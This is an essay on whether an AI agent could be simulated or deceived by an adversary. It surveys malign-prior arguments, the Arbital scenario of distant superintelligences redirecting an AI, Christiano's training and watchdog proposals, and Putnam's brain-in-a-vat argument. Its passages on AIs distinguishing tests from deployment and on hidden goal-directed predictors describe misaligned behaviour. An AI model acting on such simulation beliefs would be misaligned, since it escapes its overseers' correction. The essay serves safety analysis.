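# Could an AI agent be simulated or deceived by an adversary? Whether the hypothesis is well defined, and what it takes to assess it

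## What the hypotheses say and what assessing one involves

The simulation-based deception hypothesis says that an agent's observations come from someone who is running a copy of the agent in a made-up environment to influence what it believes or does. The agent is usually an AI system. The adversary is whoever runs the simulation and wants the agent, or its counterpart outside the simulation, to act against its own goals or those of its designers. The adversary could be a hostile alien intelligence, but it need not be malicious. It could also be a group of humans trying to restrain a dangerous machine. People who work on AI safety have discussed both cases. A milder, related hypothesis is that the agent is being tested, which is true of some AI systems every day.

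### Agents, priors and training

Suppose a program runs a greenhouse. Once a minute it receives an observation, which consists of the temperature, the humidity and perhaps a message from the owner. It responds with an action, such as opening a vent. Its observation history is everything it has received so far. Its world model is the part that predicts the next readings from that history and the action it is about to take. Its reward is a number the engineers compute from the results, such as the value of the tomatoes minus the heating bill, and training adjusts the program to increase this number. The engineers train it on ten years of logged readings and in a software model of a greenhouse. Deployment begins when they connect it to real vents. While the program was running in the software model, the hypothesis "these readings come from a simulation" was correct.

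A prior is the set of probabilities an agent gives to hypotheses before it has observed anything. A Bayesian agent then updates by one rule, in which h is a hypothesis and o the observation history:

P(h | o) ∝ P(h) × P(o | h)

Suppose the greenhouse program starts with a 1% probability that its thermometer has stuck. It then receives the same reading for hours, which is certain if the thermometer has stuck and has a 1 in 50 chance if it works. The odds of a fault rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about one in three.

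The standard theoretical example of an agent that acts only on probabilities over hypotheses is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI as having a prior over all computable environments and picking the actions with the highest expected reward under that prior. No computer could run AIXI, but anyone can inspect its prior because it is part of the definition. The prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which is roughly the programming language in which the agent states its hypotheses. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) discusses cases in which an unlucky or adversarial choice of this machine makes AIXI misbehave drastically.

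Nobody writes a prior for a neural network. Engineers choose the data and a loss, which is a measure of error, and an optimiser adjusts the network's numbers until the loss is low. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that fitting a network still uses an implicit prior, and that this prior is "wrong" and makes networks generalise in ways people do not endorse. The probability that the network is in a simulation isn't written anywhere in it, so anyone who wants that figure has to infer it from the network's outputs, which depend on the training data. A controller trained only on temperatures may contain nothing that corresponds to the question, while a language model's training text may well include the whole debate about it.

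AIXI is also a Cartesian agent, meaning it is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through fixed input and output channels. A real machine is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world it acts on. This matters for simulations because, as *Embedded Agency* points out, a world much larger than the agent might contain other copies of it, and then it has no single well-defined place where it receives observations and acts. If the greenhouse program runs in two places on the same inputs, the action "open the vent" happens in both.

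### Four cases

A rival company might steal the greenhouse program and run it on invented readings, with an invented owner who asks for the door code. The agent would then be both simulated and deceived, as the full hypothesis describes. The rival may want something from the copy, such as the code. Or the rival's target may be the original, which has information that such copies exist but can't determine whether it is one of them.

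An agent can also be simulated without being deceived. A botanist might run the agent inside a climate model to forecast next year's harvest, with no interest in what it believes. The best-known simulations in philosophy, Nick Bostrom's "ancestor simulations", are mostly of this kind. In them, an advanced civilisation reruns its own history. Bostrom (2025) writes in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that the inhabitants of such a world would clarify nothing by calling it not "really real". Their world would be one part of reality, and the computer that runs it another. The distinction between simulation and deception is not sharp, though. Bostrom also thinks that simulators who wanted to stay hidden could prevent anomalies or edit the memories of anyone who had seen one, and simulators who did that would be deceiving people about at least one thing.

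Deception does not require a simulation either. A thief can feed a recording of yesterday's readings into the sensor cable, and the program, still running on its own hardware, will open and close real vents based on false information. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi proposes that humanity's distant descendants run simulated societies to influence young AIs. If the simulations prove unconvincing, they would set aside physical planets where life evolves and builds AI while tiny robots keep watch. An AI on such a planet could establish beyond doubt that it was made of ordinary matter and still be wrong about its situation. Arguments that rule out simulation therefore do not rule out this kind of deception.

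The agent's own developers use the same methods as the rival. They send the greenhouse program a fake message from the owner, ordering it to switch off the frost alarm, and watch what it does. But their purpose is usually to find out what the program would do, and they know which runs are tests. *Message to Any Future AI*, a text addressed to machines that do not exist yet, describes an extreme case. It tells the AI reading it that the AI is probably in a simulation, with an unknown number of levels, meant to test whether it is benevolent to humans.

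In all four cases, somebody chose the observations or the process that generates them. A stuck thermometer is different because it sticks whether or not the program suspects it, and a second thermometer will usually expose it. Somebody who controls the observations can also choose what the second thermometer shows, and a thief who knows that an unvarying reading arouses suspicion will play back readings that vary. The program can learn from its logs how thermometers wear out, and use that to estimate the probability of a fault. But the probability of a simulator depends on what somebody wants and has the means to do, and the logs may contain very little evidence about that.

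### Where the idea comes from

These hypotheses go back to a thought experiment in Descartes's *Meditations* (1641). Descartes begins with ordinary error, noting that the senses mislead people about things that are small or far away. He then says that no conclusive sign distinguishes dreaming from waking, and finally supposes that an evil spirit, "supremely powerful and cunning", is doing all it can to deceive him. He thought he could safely be this distrustful because he was seeking knowledge and did not have to act on it. An AI agent usually does have to act, for example by choosing whether to open a vent or leave it shut.

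In his 2003 simulation argument, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations almost never run significant numbers of ancestor simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. He distinguishes the argument from Descartes' demon because it starts by accepting what we believe about the world, including what computers could one day do. He gives the third possibility a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number.

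In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed a way to use the idea to influence a rogue AI that was about to destroy humanity. On the SL4 mailing list, he suggested that people publicly promise that, if the future went well, they would ask a friendly AI to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals and observations, and bring it to the point of decision. They would switch the copy off if it attacked, and let it achieve its goal in some harmless way if it relented. A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not be sure whether it was the original or the copy. Nelson thought the chance of success was small but not negligible. He kept a list on his blog of ways the plan could fail, which he later revised as *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). Several entries in the original list concern how the AI was created. Programmers convinced that their own world is real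 might write that belief into the AI as an axiom, or an evolutionary process might produce the same axiom because it is useful. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* later took up the idea under the name "anthropic capture", as Matolcsi recounts.

Nelson's simulators were on humanity's side, whereas the worry around 2016 was about adversarial ones. In a 2016 blog post discussed in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, Christiano argued that the universal prior, a mathematically idealised starting point for prediction, might be "malign" because agents inside some of its hypotheses would try to steer whoever relied on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, described a related attack on an AI's beliefs about its surroundings.

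### How a distant superintelligence could change an AI's most probable environment

In Yudkowsky's entry in the online reference work Arbital, *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, the target is an AI whose goals refer to the causes of its inputs. His example is a "do what I mean" AI that infers that programmers typed the keystrokes it receives, models those programmers, and tries to do what they really wanted.

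Suppose a distant superintelligence simulates many copies of this AI, or many AIs that this AI cannot distinguish from itself by introspection. If there are a million copies and one original, an AI that spreads its belief evenly among them gives itself about a one-in-a-million chance of being the original. The most likely cause of its keystrokes is then the simulation. The superintelligence decides what is true in the simulation, including who the programmers are and what they want, so an AI built to serve its programmers ends up serving characters the superintelligence invented.

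The local AI cannot see any of this happening. The harm comes from its own model of what distant superintelligences would do. Yudkowsky relies here on logical decision theory, a family of rules under which an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its reasoning wherever anyone computes or predicts that output. A superintelligence that follows such a rule treats its choice to simulate as tied to the local AI's prediction of that choice. The local AI can foresee this, so it expects the copies to exist and updates its beliefs accordingly. Running the copies would take the superintelligence a modest amount of computing, and it might gain control of everything the local AI could ever reach. It would prefer that the local AI expect the copies without anyone having to run them.

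Yudkowsky expects the attack to work by default under three conditions:

1. The AI reasons about the causes of its inputs by "naturalized induction" or something like it, that is, as a physical thing inside the world it is trying to explain.
2. It models distant superintelligences as likely to use logical decision theories and to care about what happens in our part of the universe.
3. Its preferences are of a kind that beliefs about the environment can redirect.

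None of these is true of every agent. Each depends on the system's design and beliefs, so the argument doesn't support a conclusion about AI in general. Yudkowsky's own remedy is to change the design. In a companion entry, Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, he suggests designing the first advanced AI so that it does not think about aliens at all. He admits that this means keeping a capable system away from a question it would naturally run into, for instance when trying to explain why we have seen no aliens.

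In the comments under Arbital's first entry, Christiano thought it futile to try to keep sophisticated systems from having a thought that humans can have. He saw the extreme version of the problem as a failure of learning. An AI that is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation could make tens of thousands of mistakes, but one would hope it learned the general lesson after the hundredth time it turned out to be in the real world. The reply he got was that the belief might be true, since simulating a young AI takes little compute. If the copies really exist, a safeguard that removes only false beliefs will not remove this one.

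Both points can be true. Correction during training shapes what the AI does, and an exact copy with the same history of corrections will have the same habits. But correction doesn't change whether most of the AIs with those habits are copies.

### The steps of an assessment

Anyone who wants to say how seriously a particular agent should take a particular version of the hypothesis has six questions to answer.

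1. What does the hypothesis predict? "Someone is simulating the greenhouse" fits every possible reading. It begins to exclude some once it names a simulator and a purpose, and people disagree about whether it must also describe how the agent was trained.
2. Can the agent mean it? Hilary Putnam argued that a brain that had spent its whole existence in a vat could not truthfully think that it was in one, and a program that has only ever handled temperatures raises a similar doubt.
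3. Which copies count? They might be exact duplicates with the same history, or anything the agent cannot tell apart from itself.
4. What prior should the agent start from? Even for AIXI, whose definition leaves nothing vague except the choice of machine, Christiano was content to leave open whether the probability of being in a simulation comes out at 50% or 99.999%.
5. What evidence bears on it? Bostrom points out that a window could pop up announcing the simulation. He also points out that capable simulators could fake the result of any experiment designed to catch them.
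6. What should the agent do? At 99% confidence that the frost is fake, the greenhouse program should still leave the alarm on if the alarm costs nothing in a fake greenhouse and saves the crop in a real one. Nelson's promise was an attempt to upset that calculation, by giving the AI something to lose in the simulation.

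## Stating the hypothesis: does it need the agent's training setup?

The disagreement about training surfaced in the comments on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), a post that partly accepts the view that the universal prior could be malign. It was published on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who study idealised agents. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Malign Prior Arguments*, dates the post to 4 April 2025 and lists 34 comments.

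In one thread, a reader suggested that the problem might lie more in the agent's decision rule than in its beliefs. Simulators would bother with an agent only if it would give in, so an agent that refused could expect them to leave it alone. Another reader doubted this, because an agent needs a model of its situation to reason about simulators, and that model comes from a prior that may itself be malign. To the agent, this reader wrote, malign hypotheses are "just beliefs about the way the world is". An agent in a textbook decision problem starts with a true model, but a real agent has to learn which kind of world it is in.

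The commenter replied to the doubter that all of this happens inside the agent's head. While going about its daily life, the agent wonders whether an evil demon is simulating it and will give it −10^(10^(10^10)) units of utility unless its next action is the one the demon wants. The commenter did not see "why this is obviously ill-defined without further specification of the training setup".

The doubter objected to the notation. The demon's proponent had used the symbol L_A for a "logical counterfactual" that the agent could perform. The doubter took a logical counterfactual to be a model of the world with one fact changed and the consequences worked through, and could not tell which fact L_A was supposed to change. The doubter also suggested dropping the demon and imagining that the agent's world model is a black box that one day starts predicting that most available actions lead to −10^10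 utility. The doubter thought that having malign hypotheses in one's world model is like this, and that the belief about a simulation is an extra complication.

The black-box version doesn't mention a training setup either, so these two readers disagreed less than they seemed to, and neither argued that the setup is needed. The argument for needing it has to come from other comments under the post, about which predictions anyone ever checks, and from Christiano's older writing on Arbital.

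### Predictions and payoffs

Consider an agent that chooses actions by their expected payoff. It computes something like this for each action a:

value(a) = Σ_h P(h | history) × Σ_o P(o | history, a, h) × U(o)

Here h ranges over hypotheses, o ranges over the possible next observations, and U(o) is the payoff if o occurs. In this formula, a hypothesis affects the choice only through its probability and what it predicts for each action. The agent's training may well explain why P(h) has the value it does, but given that value, the explanation makes no difference to the next action.

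In the greenhouse, the demon hypothesis might be that opening the vent brings a reward of −10^10 within the minute and leaving it shut brings +1. This is as definite as a weather forecast. If an ordinary decision about the vent is worth up to 10,000 units, the hypothesis starts to affect the decision at a probability of about one in a million, because 10^10 × 10^−6 = 10,000. If the tower of tens in the original comment replaced 10^10, any probability an engineer could write down would be enough.

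It would also be odd to require a causal history for this hypothesis and no other. "The thermometer has stuck" means something whether the program learned about thermometers from logs or from a manual. People can understand Descartes's demon without having heard of natural selection, even though natural selection is a large part of how they came to have their beliefs.

The black-box version shows a drawback of this view. The same two numbers would also fit a greenhouse where somebody had wired explosives to the vent, or one where a bug had corrupted the reward. All of these cases are the same to the agent choosing its next action, but they are very different to an engineer who finds it refusing to open the vent, because in one of them the vent really is wired to explosives. The doubter's hypothesis is definite, but it is no longer about simulation.

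Vague versions of the hypothesis fail by this view's standard. Another commenter under Wyeth's post objected that simulation hypotheses "predict everything", so an agent that learns it is in a simulation learns nothing about what the simulators value. If so, the hypotheses supply no payoffs to put into the formula. Wyeth replied that he had already allowed for this. If only one simple universe contained would-be simulators, the universal prior would predict what they valued, though this might be hard to work out in practice. If many universes did, the simulators might need to coordinate, but even without coordination their values might have enough in common to push in one direction. This reply keeps the hypothesis definite only by adding substantial assumptions about who the simulators are.

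### What the setup could add

Suppose the black box does start to predict disaster for open vents. The cause could be a bug, a pattern picked up from stories about greenhouses, or a predictor inside the network with goals of its own, which the commenters call a mesa-optimiser. All three would produce the same predictions today but may produce different ones later. A bug will probably continue as before, while a predictor with goals might return to being accurate until another false prediction would serve those goals. A complete hypothesis would cover these later predictions too, as a defender of the predictions-and-payoffs view can fairly say, but nobody can get a complete hypothesis from a black box alone, so anyone who wants to know what the box will predict later has to look at how it came about.

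It also matters whether anyone ever checks the predictions. One of the commenters defended a cut-down form of Solomonoff induction that gives equal weight to all programs of some fixed length that finish within a time limit T. This predictor has a guarantee. Its total excess error, compared with any efficient predictor P* among its programs, is at most K(P*) bits, where K(P*) is roughly the length of the shortest program for P*. The reason is that the predictor is a weighted average which includes P*, so it can never do worse than P* by more than the logarithm of P*'s weight:

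−log₂ M(data) ≤ −log₂ P*(data) + K(P*)

A forecaster that gave probability p to what then happened has a loss of log₂(1/p) bits. If K(P*) is 100 bits, the average's total loss over its whole existence is at most 100 bits more than that of P*.

The critic in this thread knew the bound and thought it useless for this purpose. A single forecast that gives a one-in-a-million chance to what then happens uses about 20 bits, so the predictor could do this five times and stay within its allowance. A hypothesis with goals can be accurate for ten years and save its one false prediction for the decision it cares about. It can also make false predictions only about actions the agent is unlikely to take, which uses none of the allowance because nobody ever observes the outcome. The critic offered "maybe" $400 for a post explaining why the bound rules such hypotheses out. The bound's defender conceded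 that the guarantee fails in real life, where programs can do things other than output predictions and might, for example, try to trick the hardware they run on.

A different commenter applied the point to promises and threats. An agent that does what a supposed simulator wants will soon find out whether the promised reward arrives. A threat can stay effective much longer, because an agent that obeys never learns what would have happened if it hadn't. Someone replied that a broken promise may also be discovered too late, if the agent has already done something irreversible such as handing over power.

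All this affects whether a false hypothesis can survive in an agent, not how definite the hypothesis is. The hypothesis does become less definite when what the simulator does depends on the agent's own policy. Suppose the rival company would run 1,000 copies of the greenhouse program if it expected them to give up the door code, and none otherwise. If the program would give up the code, 1,000 of its 1,001 instances are simulated, and if it would keep the code, none are. The program's chance of being simulated is therefore undefined until we specify what it would do if asked for the code. The commenter who proposed the demon had relied on this dependence when arguing that an agent could refuse.

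Strictly speaking, this requires only the agent's policy, not the history that produced it. But a simulator who has never seen the agent must predict its policy from other information. For the distant superintelligences in the Arbital scenario, the best information may well be how young civilisations tend to build and train their machines.

### Three agents

The two views are easier to judge when applied to particular agents. The table's cells describe what would be different in the world, whether or not the agent could notice.

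| Agent | Not simulated | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with a fixed prior over programs | The observations come from a sensor in the world that the true program describes | The true program describes another world, where somebody runs a copy and chooses its observations |
| Imitator that a human corrects 1% of the time | A request for a human decision goes to the human | The request goes to whatever the simulator has put in the human's place |
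| Reward-trained network | Its outputs move real vents, and the engineers may or may not score them | Its outputs go into software, and whoever runs the software decides whether to score them, and for what |

The demon's proponent is right about the Bayesian agent, which had no training in the engineers' sense and has only a programming language, a prior and its data. Both possibilities are programs, each with a length and a prediction for every action. If the program with the simulator is ten bits longer, it starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight, and that ratio stays the same as long as the two predict the same observations.

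"Am I simulated?" can lose its meaning for a Bayesian too if the programs it uses as hypotheses must finish in a reasonable time, because those programs may no longer describe worlds. A commenter pointed out that a time limit will usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because computing it takes far too long. The remaining programs are shortcuts that predict well, and perhaps none of them describes a world with either a greenhouse or a simulator in it. The defender of the time limit didn't mind, because he wanted a predictor that works, and most of science outside particle physics also consists of approximations. The objection to this was that scientists judge the theory of evolution by how simple the theory is, without adding up the approximations they use to apply it. If the programs aren't even meant to reflect reality, it is also unclear whether they will generalise well or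 be free of goals.

The imitator comes from Arbital's *Of simulations and inductive definitions*, in which Christiano describes an AI that does each task by predicting what its user would do and then doing that. With probability 1%, a human does the task instead. This looks safe, since the AI never does what the user wouldn't. Christiano worries that the AI might get a message that the real human would throw away. The message asks the AI to run a program full of copies of the AI, in which a stand-in for the human always approves of running the program.

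The message looks the same in both situations, which differ only in the decision that comes back when somebody consults "the human". This difference is quite precise, but describing it requires mentioning the arrangement for consulting a human, which is part of the training setup. Without that arrangement, there is nothing for the imitator to be right or wrong about. It also matters that the human makes only 1% of the decisions, because on average 99 go by before the human next makes one, and the AI has a 99% chance of making any particular irreversible decision alone.

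An imitator might also never consider the question. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* starts from the intuition that a system for predicting a human in a box should model that human without needing to think about aliens. One way to encourage this is a speed prior, which penalises programs for being slow as well as for being long. It would count against a "zoo Earth" hypothesis, in which a large world surrounds the one being predicted, though the post doesn't present the speed prior itself as a likely solution. An imitator that had learned only a local model of its user would predict "throw it away" in every copy, simulated or not. Whether being simulated affects the imitator's behaviour therefore depends on which model it learned in training.

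Christiano notes that his discussion applies equally to an approval-directed agent, which picks the action it expects its overseer to approve of. A network trained on reward is further from the Bayesian than either of these. Training reinforced whatever outputs earned reward and did not require any part of the network to make predictions. If the network simply maps readings to vent positions, even the black-box version of the hypothesis does not apply to it, because it has no world model that could start predicting −10^10.

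The greenhouse program also learned partly in the engineers' software. Three different networks could all earn full marks there. One represents nothing about its situation, another represents the greenhouse as real, and the third correctly represents that it is in the engineers' software and that they are scoring it. The engineers can't tell the networks apart by their scores, but the networks may behave differently once they connect the program to real vents, if something in the readings reveals the change.

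For this agent, "simulated" is incomplete without specifying whose simulation it is. The engineers' simulation adjusts the network, which has trained in it for a long time. The rival company's simulation probably does not adjust the network, or adjusts it towards handing over the code. A network could correctly classify its situation as "a simulation" and still behave badly because it confuses the two kinds. The demon's proponent has a good case for an agent with explicit hypotheses and payoffs, but for a trained network, most of the meaning of "simulated" comes from the training setup.

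### Training an agent to expect that it is real

If training determines so much, engineers could try to use it to teach an agent that it isn't simulated, and Christiano sketches how in the Arbital essay. Whenever the operators run the AI in earnest, they use one designated machine, the "real computer". During training they also run many copies on other hardware, which they later delete or set aside for unimportant work. If 999 copies run elsewhere and one runs on the real computer, an AI that counts instances gives itself a 0.1% chance of being the real one. But the prediction "I am on the real computer" has come true every time in the history that survives, so the AI can learn to make it with confidence.

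An attacker could also restart the AI from an old state, and Christiano describes an exercise that mimics this. He calls a history real if it was the first of its length to run on the real computer and every earlier part of it was also real. The operators save each state, and from time to time they reset the AI to an earlier one, let it run, and then return it to its real history. For example, they might save the greenhouse program at nine on Monday and restore that state fifty times during the week. At 9:01 in each rerun, the program's history is the same length as one that has already run, so the rerun isn't real. Of the 51 instances that start from the Monday state, only the original continues a real history. The hope is that the program learns to expect the original's future.

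Christiano thought this was "probably not a very good idea" because the AI might learn a different rule, that it will have experiences which nobody later erases. The two rules always agree in training, so an AI that understands its own training would find that this different rule explains everything it has seen. Outside training, an attacker can make the rules disagree by running copies of the AI and keeping their records permanently. An AI that learned the different rule will then expect to be one of the attacker's copies.

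An attacker with more computing power could simulate the whole of training, and the "real computer" would then be inside the simulation. The AI may also have learned to trust any number of other markers, such as the real computer's clock or serial number, which an attacker can copy. More training of the same kind doesn't help, because all the markers appear together in every new example. Christiano concludes that it is hard to say which model the AI will have learned without some view of how it is reasoning.

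His other proposals avoid having to teach the AI which copy it is. One is to write the operator's judgement as a program, such as a brain emulation or anything that predicts what people would consider catastrophically bad, and define the AI's task by that program's output. The right answer would then be the same inside and outside a simulation, so the imitator's row in the table would be empty. If the emulation takes too much compute to run often, though, the AI has to guess its output, and it may suspect that a simulator has tampered with the code. Parts of the AI that learn from internal training signals could be open to the same kind of influence.

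Another proposal is for AIs to share corrections so that mistakes are survivable. If a million such AIs decide at the same moment and humans make 1% of the decisions themselves, about 10,000 of the systems receive a correction at once and can pass it to the rest. This fails if the first mistake changes how the systems behave afterwards, so Christiano suggested making dangerous actions slow enough for corrections to arrive. He still found a world organised this way "unreasonably precarious".

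Christiano also suggests a watchdog, a second system that calls in the human whenever it estimates more than a 0.0001% chance that the user would judge an action to be a critical failure. Even if the watchdog puts the probability that it is simulated at 99.999%, the remaining 0.001% is ten times the threshold, so it will still call the human about an action that would certainly be disastrous in reality. It only needs to be able to learn that it is real from modest evidence, about as much as 20 coin flips provide. He left open whether anyone can build a watchdog this cautious without asking the human too many questions.

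He preferred to understand how the system reasons and train it directly to reason acceptably. A system trained this way could know that simulated copies of it may exist and still do what the human would do. He saw no reliable way to rule the problem out, but thought people would probably find one in future, and he expected to see the failure in fairly weak systems long before it became catastrophic.

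### Whether the belief can be a mistake

Saying that an AI "learns" it is real assumes that there is a correct answer to learn. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in June 2015, in an Arbital exchange about distant superintelligences. *We can imagine two regimes* (Christiano, 2015) distinguishes two cases by how badly such beliefs might affect an AI. In the "weak regime", the AI makes a few errors because of them, people correct these, and the total damage is limited. Christiano still considered this demanding, because every prediction system might make the error at once and persist in it until a human stepped in. The 99.999% case is his "strong regime".

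Yudkowsky asked whether "error" was the right word. A superintelligence would rather bluff than run the copies. But if the AI can predict the superintelligence well enough to see through a bluff, the superintelligence will run the copies, and the AI's belief that they exist will be correct.

Christiano thought that calling such beliefs true or false was "presupposing too much philosophically". He attributed the failure of learning to spreading belief evenly over all the observers one might be, which AIXI does not do. AIXI competes with every predictor, including some quite simple ones that reject the simulation argument, so its confidence that it is simulated can't become extreme. He thought everyone could agree that this confidence was lower than a percentage with more than twenty nines after the decimal point.

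A numerical example shows why this limit is useful. Suppose a predictor that rejects the simulation argument starts with a billionth of the weight of one that accepts it. Each time a correction arrives that the rejecting predictor expected and the accepting one gave a one-in-a-thousand chance, the odds shift toward the rejecting predictor by a factor of about a thousand. After three such corrections, the two have about equal weight. If the AI had started out completely certain of the simulation argument, no number of corrections would have changed its view.

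The remark about true and false is easiest to understand with a million copies and one original, all of which think "I am simulated". The thought is true for each copy and false for the original, even if everyone involved knows how many copies there are and where they run. The belief is right 99.9999% of the time if scored over all instances, but always wrong if scored only on the computer that the developers care about. Choosing a training setup includes choosing which of these scores to use. Christiano can therefore call the belief a failure of learning without denying that the copies exist. Yudkowsky can accept that and still point out that the copies exist regardless of how the developers score the belief.

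His argument also implies that training affects whether the copies exist. An adversary gains from running them only if the AI's belief in them changes what it does. If the developers build the AI that Christiano hoped for, which keeps imitating its user whatever it believes about simulations, an adversary who knows this has no reason to make the copies. An adversary who doesn't know it might still run them, and so might someone like the botanist, who only wants a forecast of next year's harvest.

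## Checking that the agent can mean it: what philosophers have said about such hypotheses

A copy can be right or wrong about being simulated only if it can think about simulation. Suppose the rival company is running the greenhouse program in a simulation, and the program prints "this greenhouse is simulated". The sentence would be true if the program meant what its engineers mean by "greenhouse" and "simulated", but it may not if it has never had contact with anything beyond one piece of software. According to content externalism, what a word or thought refers to depends on the thinker's causal history and surroundings. On this view, two programs in the same internal state could print the same sentence, and one could be right while the other was wrong.

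Putnam used this view to argue that we can know we are not brains in a vat. The argument probably doesn't prove that, but it helps show what an agent needs before it can state the hypothesis.

### Putnam's argument

Putnam begins by supposing that there are no trees on Mars and that a Martian sees a blob of paint that happens to look like one. The Martian forms a mental image exactly like a person's image of a tree. Putnam's intuition is that the Martian's image does not represent a tree, because nothing connects it to trees, not even a meeting with a visitor from Earth who has seen one.

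He then imagines a universe that contains only brains in a vat and the computers that stimulate them. It came about by chance, and the brains have always been there. Their experiences are exactly like ours. The argument in his book *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) goes roughly as follows:

1. A word refers to things of a certain kind only if the speaker's uses of it have the right sort of causal connection with those things.
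2. A brain that has spent its whole existence in a vat has no such connection with vats. It is sitting in one, but what makes it say "vat" is a part of the computer program.
3. Its word "vat" therefore does not refer to vats, nor its word "brain" to brains.
4. When it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is thinking about something else, and what it thinks is false.
5. Someone who is not in a vat and thinks "I am a brain in a vat" also thinks something false.
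6. So the thought "I am a brain in a vat" is never true, whoever has it.

Step 4 depends on what the brain's words refer to. Putnam suggested that they refer to the brain's own stream of experience, the electrical impulses that cause it, or the program features that cause the impulses. Anthony Brueckner, who wrote an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Skepticism and Content Externalism*, found the program features most plausible. On that reading, the brain's thought "Here is a tree" is usually true, because the right feature is running. "I am a brain in a vat" would mean that the brain is one program feature located inside another, which it isn't.

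Even if all six steps are correct, it doesn't follow that we are not in a vat. An envatted brain that thinks "I am not a brain in a vat" also thinks something true, since it is only denying that it is a program feature. To reach a conclusion about real vats, a speaker needs one more, seemingly trivial premise: "My sentence 'I am not a brain in a vat' is true if and only if I am not a brain in a vat." This premise is about real vats only if the speaker is speaking ordinary English, which a lifelong envatted brain doesn't speak. Brueckner objected in 1986 that the speaker couldn't know this premise without already knowing the conclusion.

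### Does a speaker know which language it speaks?

Philosophers have tried to repair the argument without this circularity. *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat* (Wright, 1992) uses the premise that my language "disquotes", meaning that a meaningful word "X" in it refers to Xs. In the language of envatted brains, "brain in a vat" does not refer to brains in a vat. The phrase is meaningful in my language, so there it refers to brains in a vat. My language is therefore different from that of envatted brains, so I am not a brain in a vat.

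The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* sides with Bob Hale's objection that disquotation works in the brains' language too. An envatted brain would contradict itself if it said that, in its language, "brain in a vat" does not refer to brains in a vat. Only someone outside the vat can truthfully use that premise, so anyone who relies on it has already assumed that they are not in a vat.

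Brueckner came to think that speakers know their own words disquote (that their word "tree" refers to trees, for example) simply by understanding their language, whichever language it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such speakers know the disquoting sentence is true without knowing which truth it expresses. Ted Warfield tried to argue without appealing to language. He argued that he thinks water is wet, that no brain in an otherwise empty world can think this, and that he is therefore not such a brain. But this requires him to know, without investigating the world, that his thought is about water. By the same reasoning, a man who thinks that his acquaintance Donald is clueless could prove that Donald exists without investigating the world.

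Another worry is that the argument, if it worked, would prevent us from knowing what our own words mean. *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* (1992) argues that a causal theory of reference does not generally have this consequence, but that Putnam's way of arguing for the theory commits him to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* finds it "far from clear" what the argument proves.

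A more modest argument may still work. A sceptic usually tells people that they know having a body rules out being a brain in a vat, and then asks how they know they are not one. But people can know this only if they have the concept of a brain in a vat, and by Putnam's premise a brain that has always been in a vat lacks that concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the sceptic's premises cannot all be true.

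The circularity is less of a problem for an AI agent than for a person, because engineers can investigate from the outside what the agent's words mean. The greenhouse program's engineers can check its training data to see whether it learned the word "vent" from real vents, from software, or from text written by people who had seen vents. The program itself can use this information only if it can trust its records, which an adversary may have written.

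### Situations the argument does not exclude

Suppose a woman has spoken English all her life, and last night someone put her brain in a vat. Her words still refer to trees and vats, so she can think "I am a brain in a vat" and be right. Brueckner accepted that Putnam's argument cannot rule this out. He also pointed out that if she was envatted recently, she still knows many things, such as where she was born. That helps somewhat if a philosopher wants to defend knowledge in general, but it helps an agent facing an adversary much less, because the adversary may need the agent to be wrong about only one thing, such as who is asking for the door code.

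The argument also has trouble with chaotic cases. In one, the computer stimulates the brain at random. In another, a whimsical demon produces each experience with no stable source behind it. Nothing regularly causes the victim's "tree" thoughts, so according to externalism its words refer to nothing and its sentences express no thoughts. Brueckner's entry suggests that these possibilities undermine themselves, because if one of them were actual there would be no sceptical argument for anyone to consider. But this shows at most that the victim cannot describe its situation. An outsider could still describe it, and the victim's inability to do so would not make the situation any better.

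Restating the hypothesis in different words may also avoid Putnam's argument. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) compares two claims someone might make after seeing the film *The Matrix*. "I am in the Matrix" is about the particular system shown in the film, while "I am in a matrix" means only that the speaker is in some computer simulation of a world. Names and words for natural kinds, such as "water", can refer to different things for speakers in different surroundings, and "brain" may be one of these words. Chalmers thinks that other words, such as "friend" and "philosopher", keep their meaning. He uses words of this second kind to define "envatted" as having a cognitive system that gets its inputs from, and sends its outputs to, a computer simulation of a world. A lifelong envatted brain could then truly think "I am envatted" even if it couldn't truly think "I am a brain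 in a vat".

The deception hypothesis seems to fit this pattern, though this is an inference from Chalmers's argument. "Someone is running a copy of me to influence what I do" contains no names and no words for natural kinds. If "someone", "copy" and "influence" are as portable as "friend", an agent can think this without ever having seen the simulator's world. But if the agent thinks "the rival company is running me on its servers", "the rival company" might refer to a character in the simulation rather than a company outside it.

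Putnam's universe also has no adversary, since it came about by chance. A real adversary has seen the outside world and may copy parts of it. If the rival company modelled its invented greenhouse on a real one, real greenhouses are among the causes of what the program calls a greenhouse. It is unclear whether such an indirect connection is enough for reference. Chalmers objects that the causal theory doesn't specify what sort of connection suffices. He mentions "phlogiston", a word from early chemistry that had many causes but referred to nothing.

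### A simulated world as a real one

Chalmers agrees with Putnam that a lifelong envatted brain would mostly be right about its surroundings, but for different reasons. He argues that "I am, and always have been, in a matrix" is equivalent to a combination of three claims about what the world is made of:

- Computation underlies physics, in the way that physics underlies chemistry.
- Beings outside physical space and time created physical space and time.
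- Our minds are also outside physical space and time, though they interact with what is inside.

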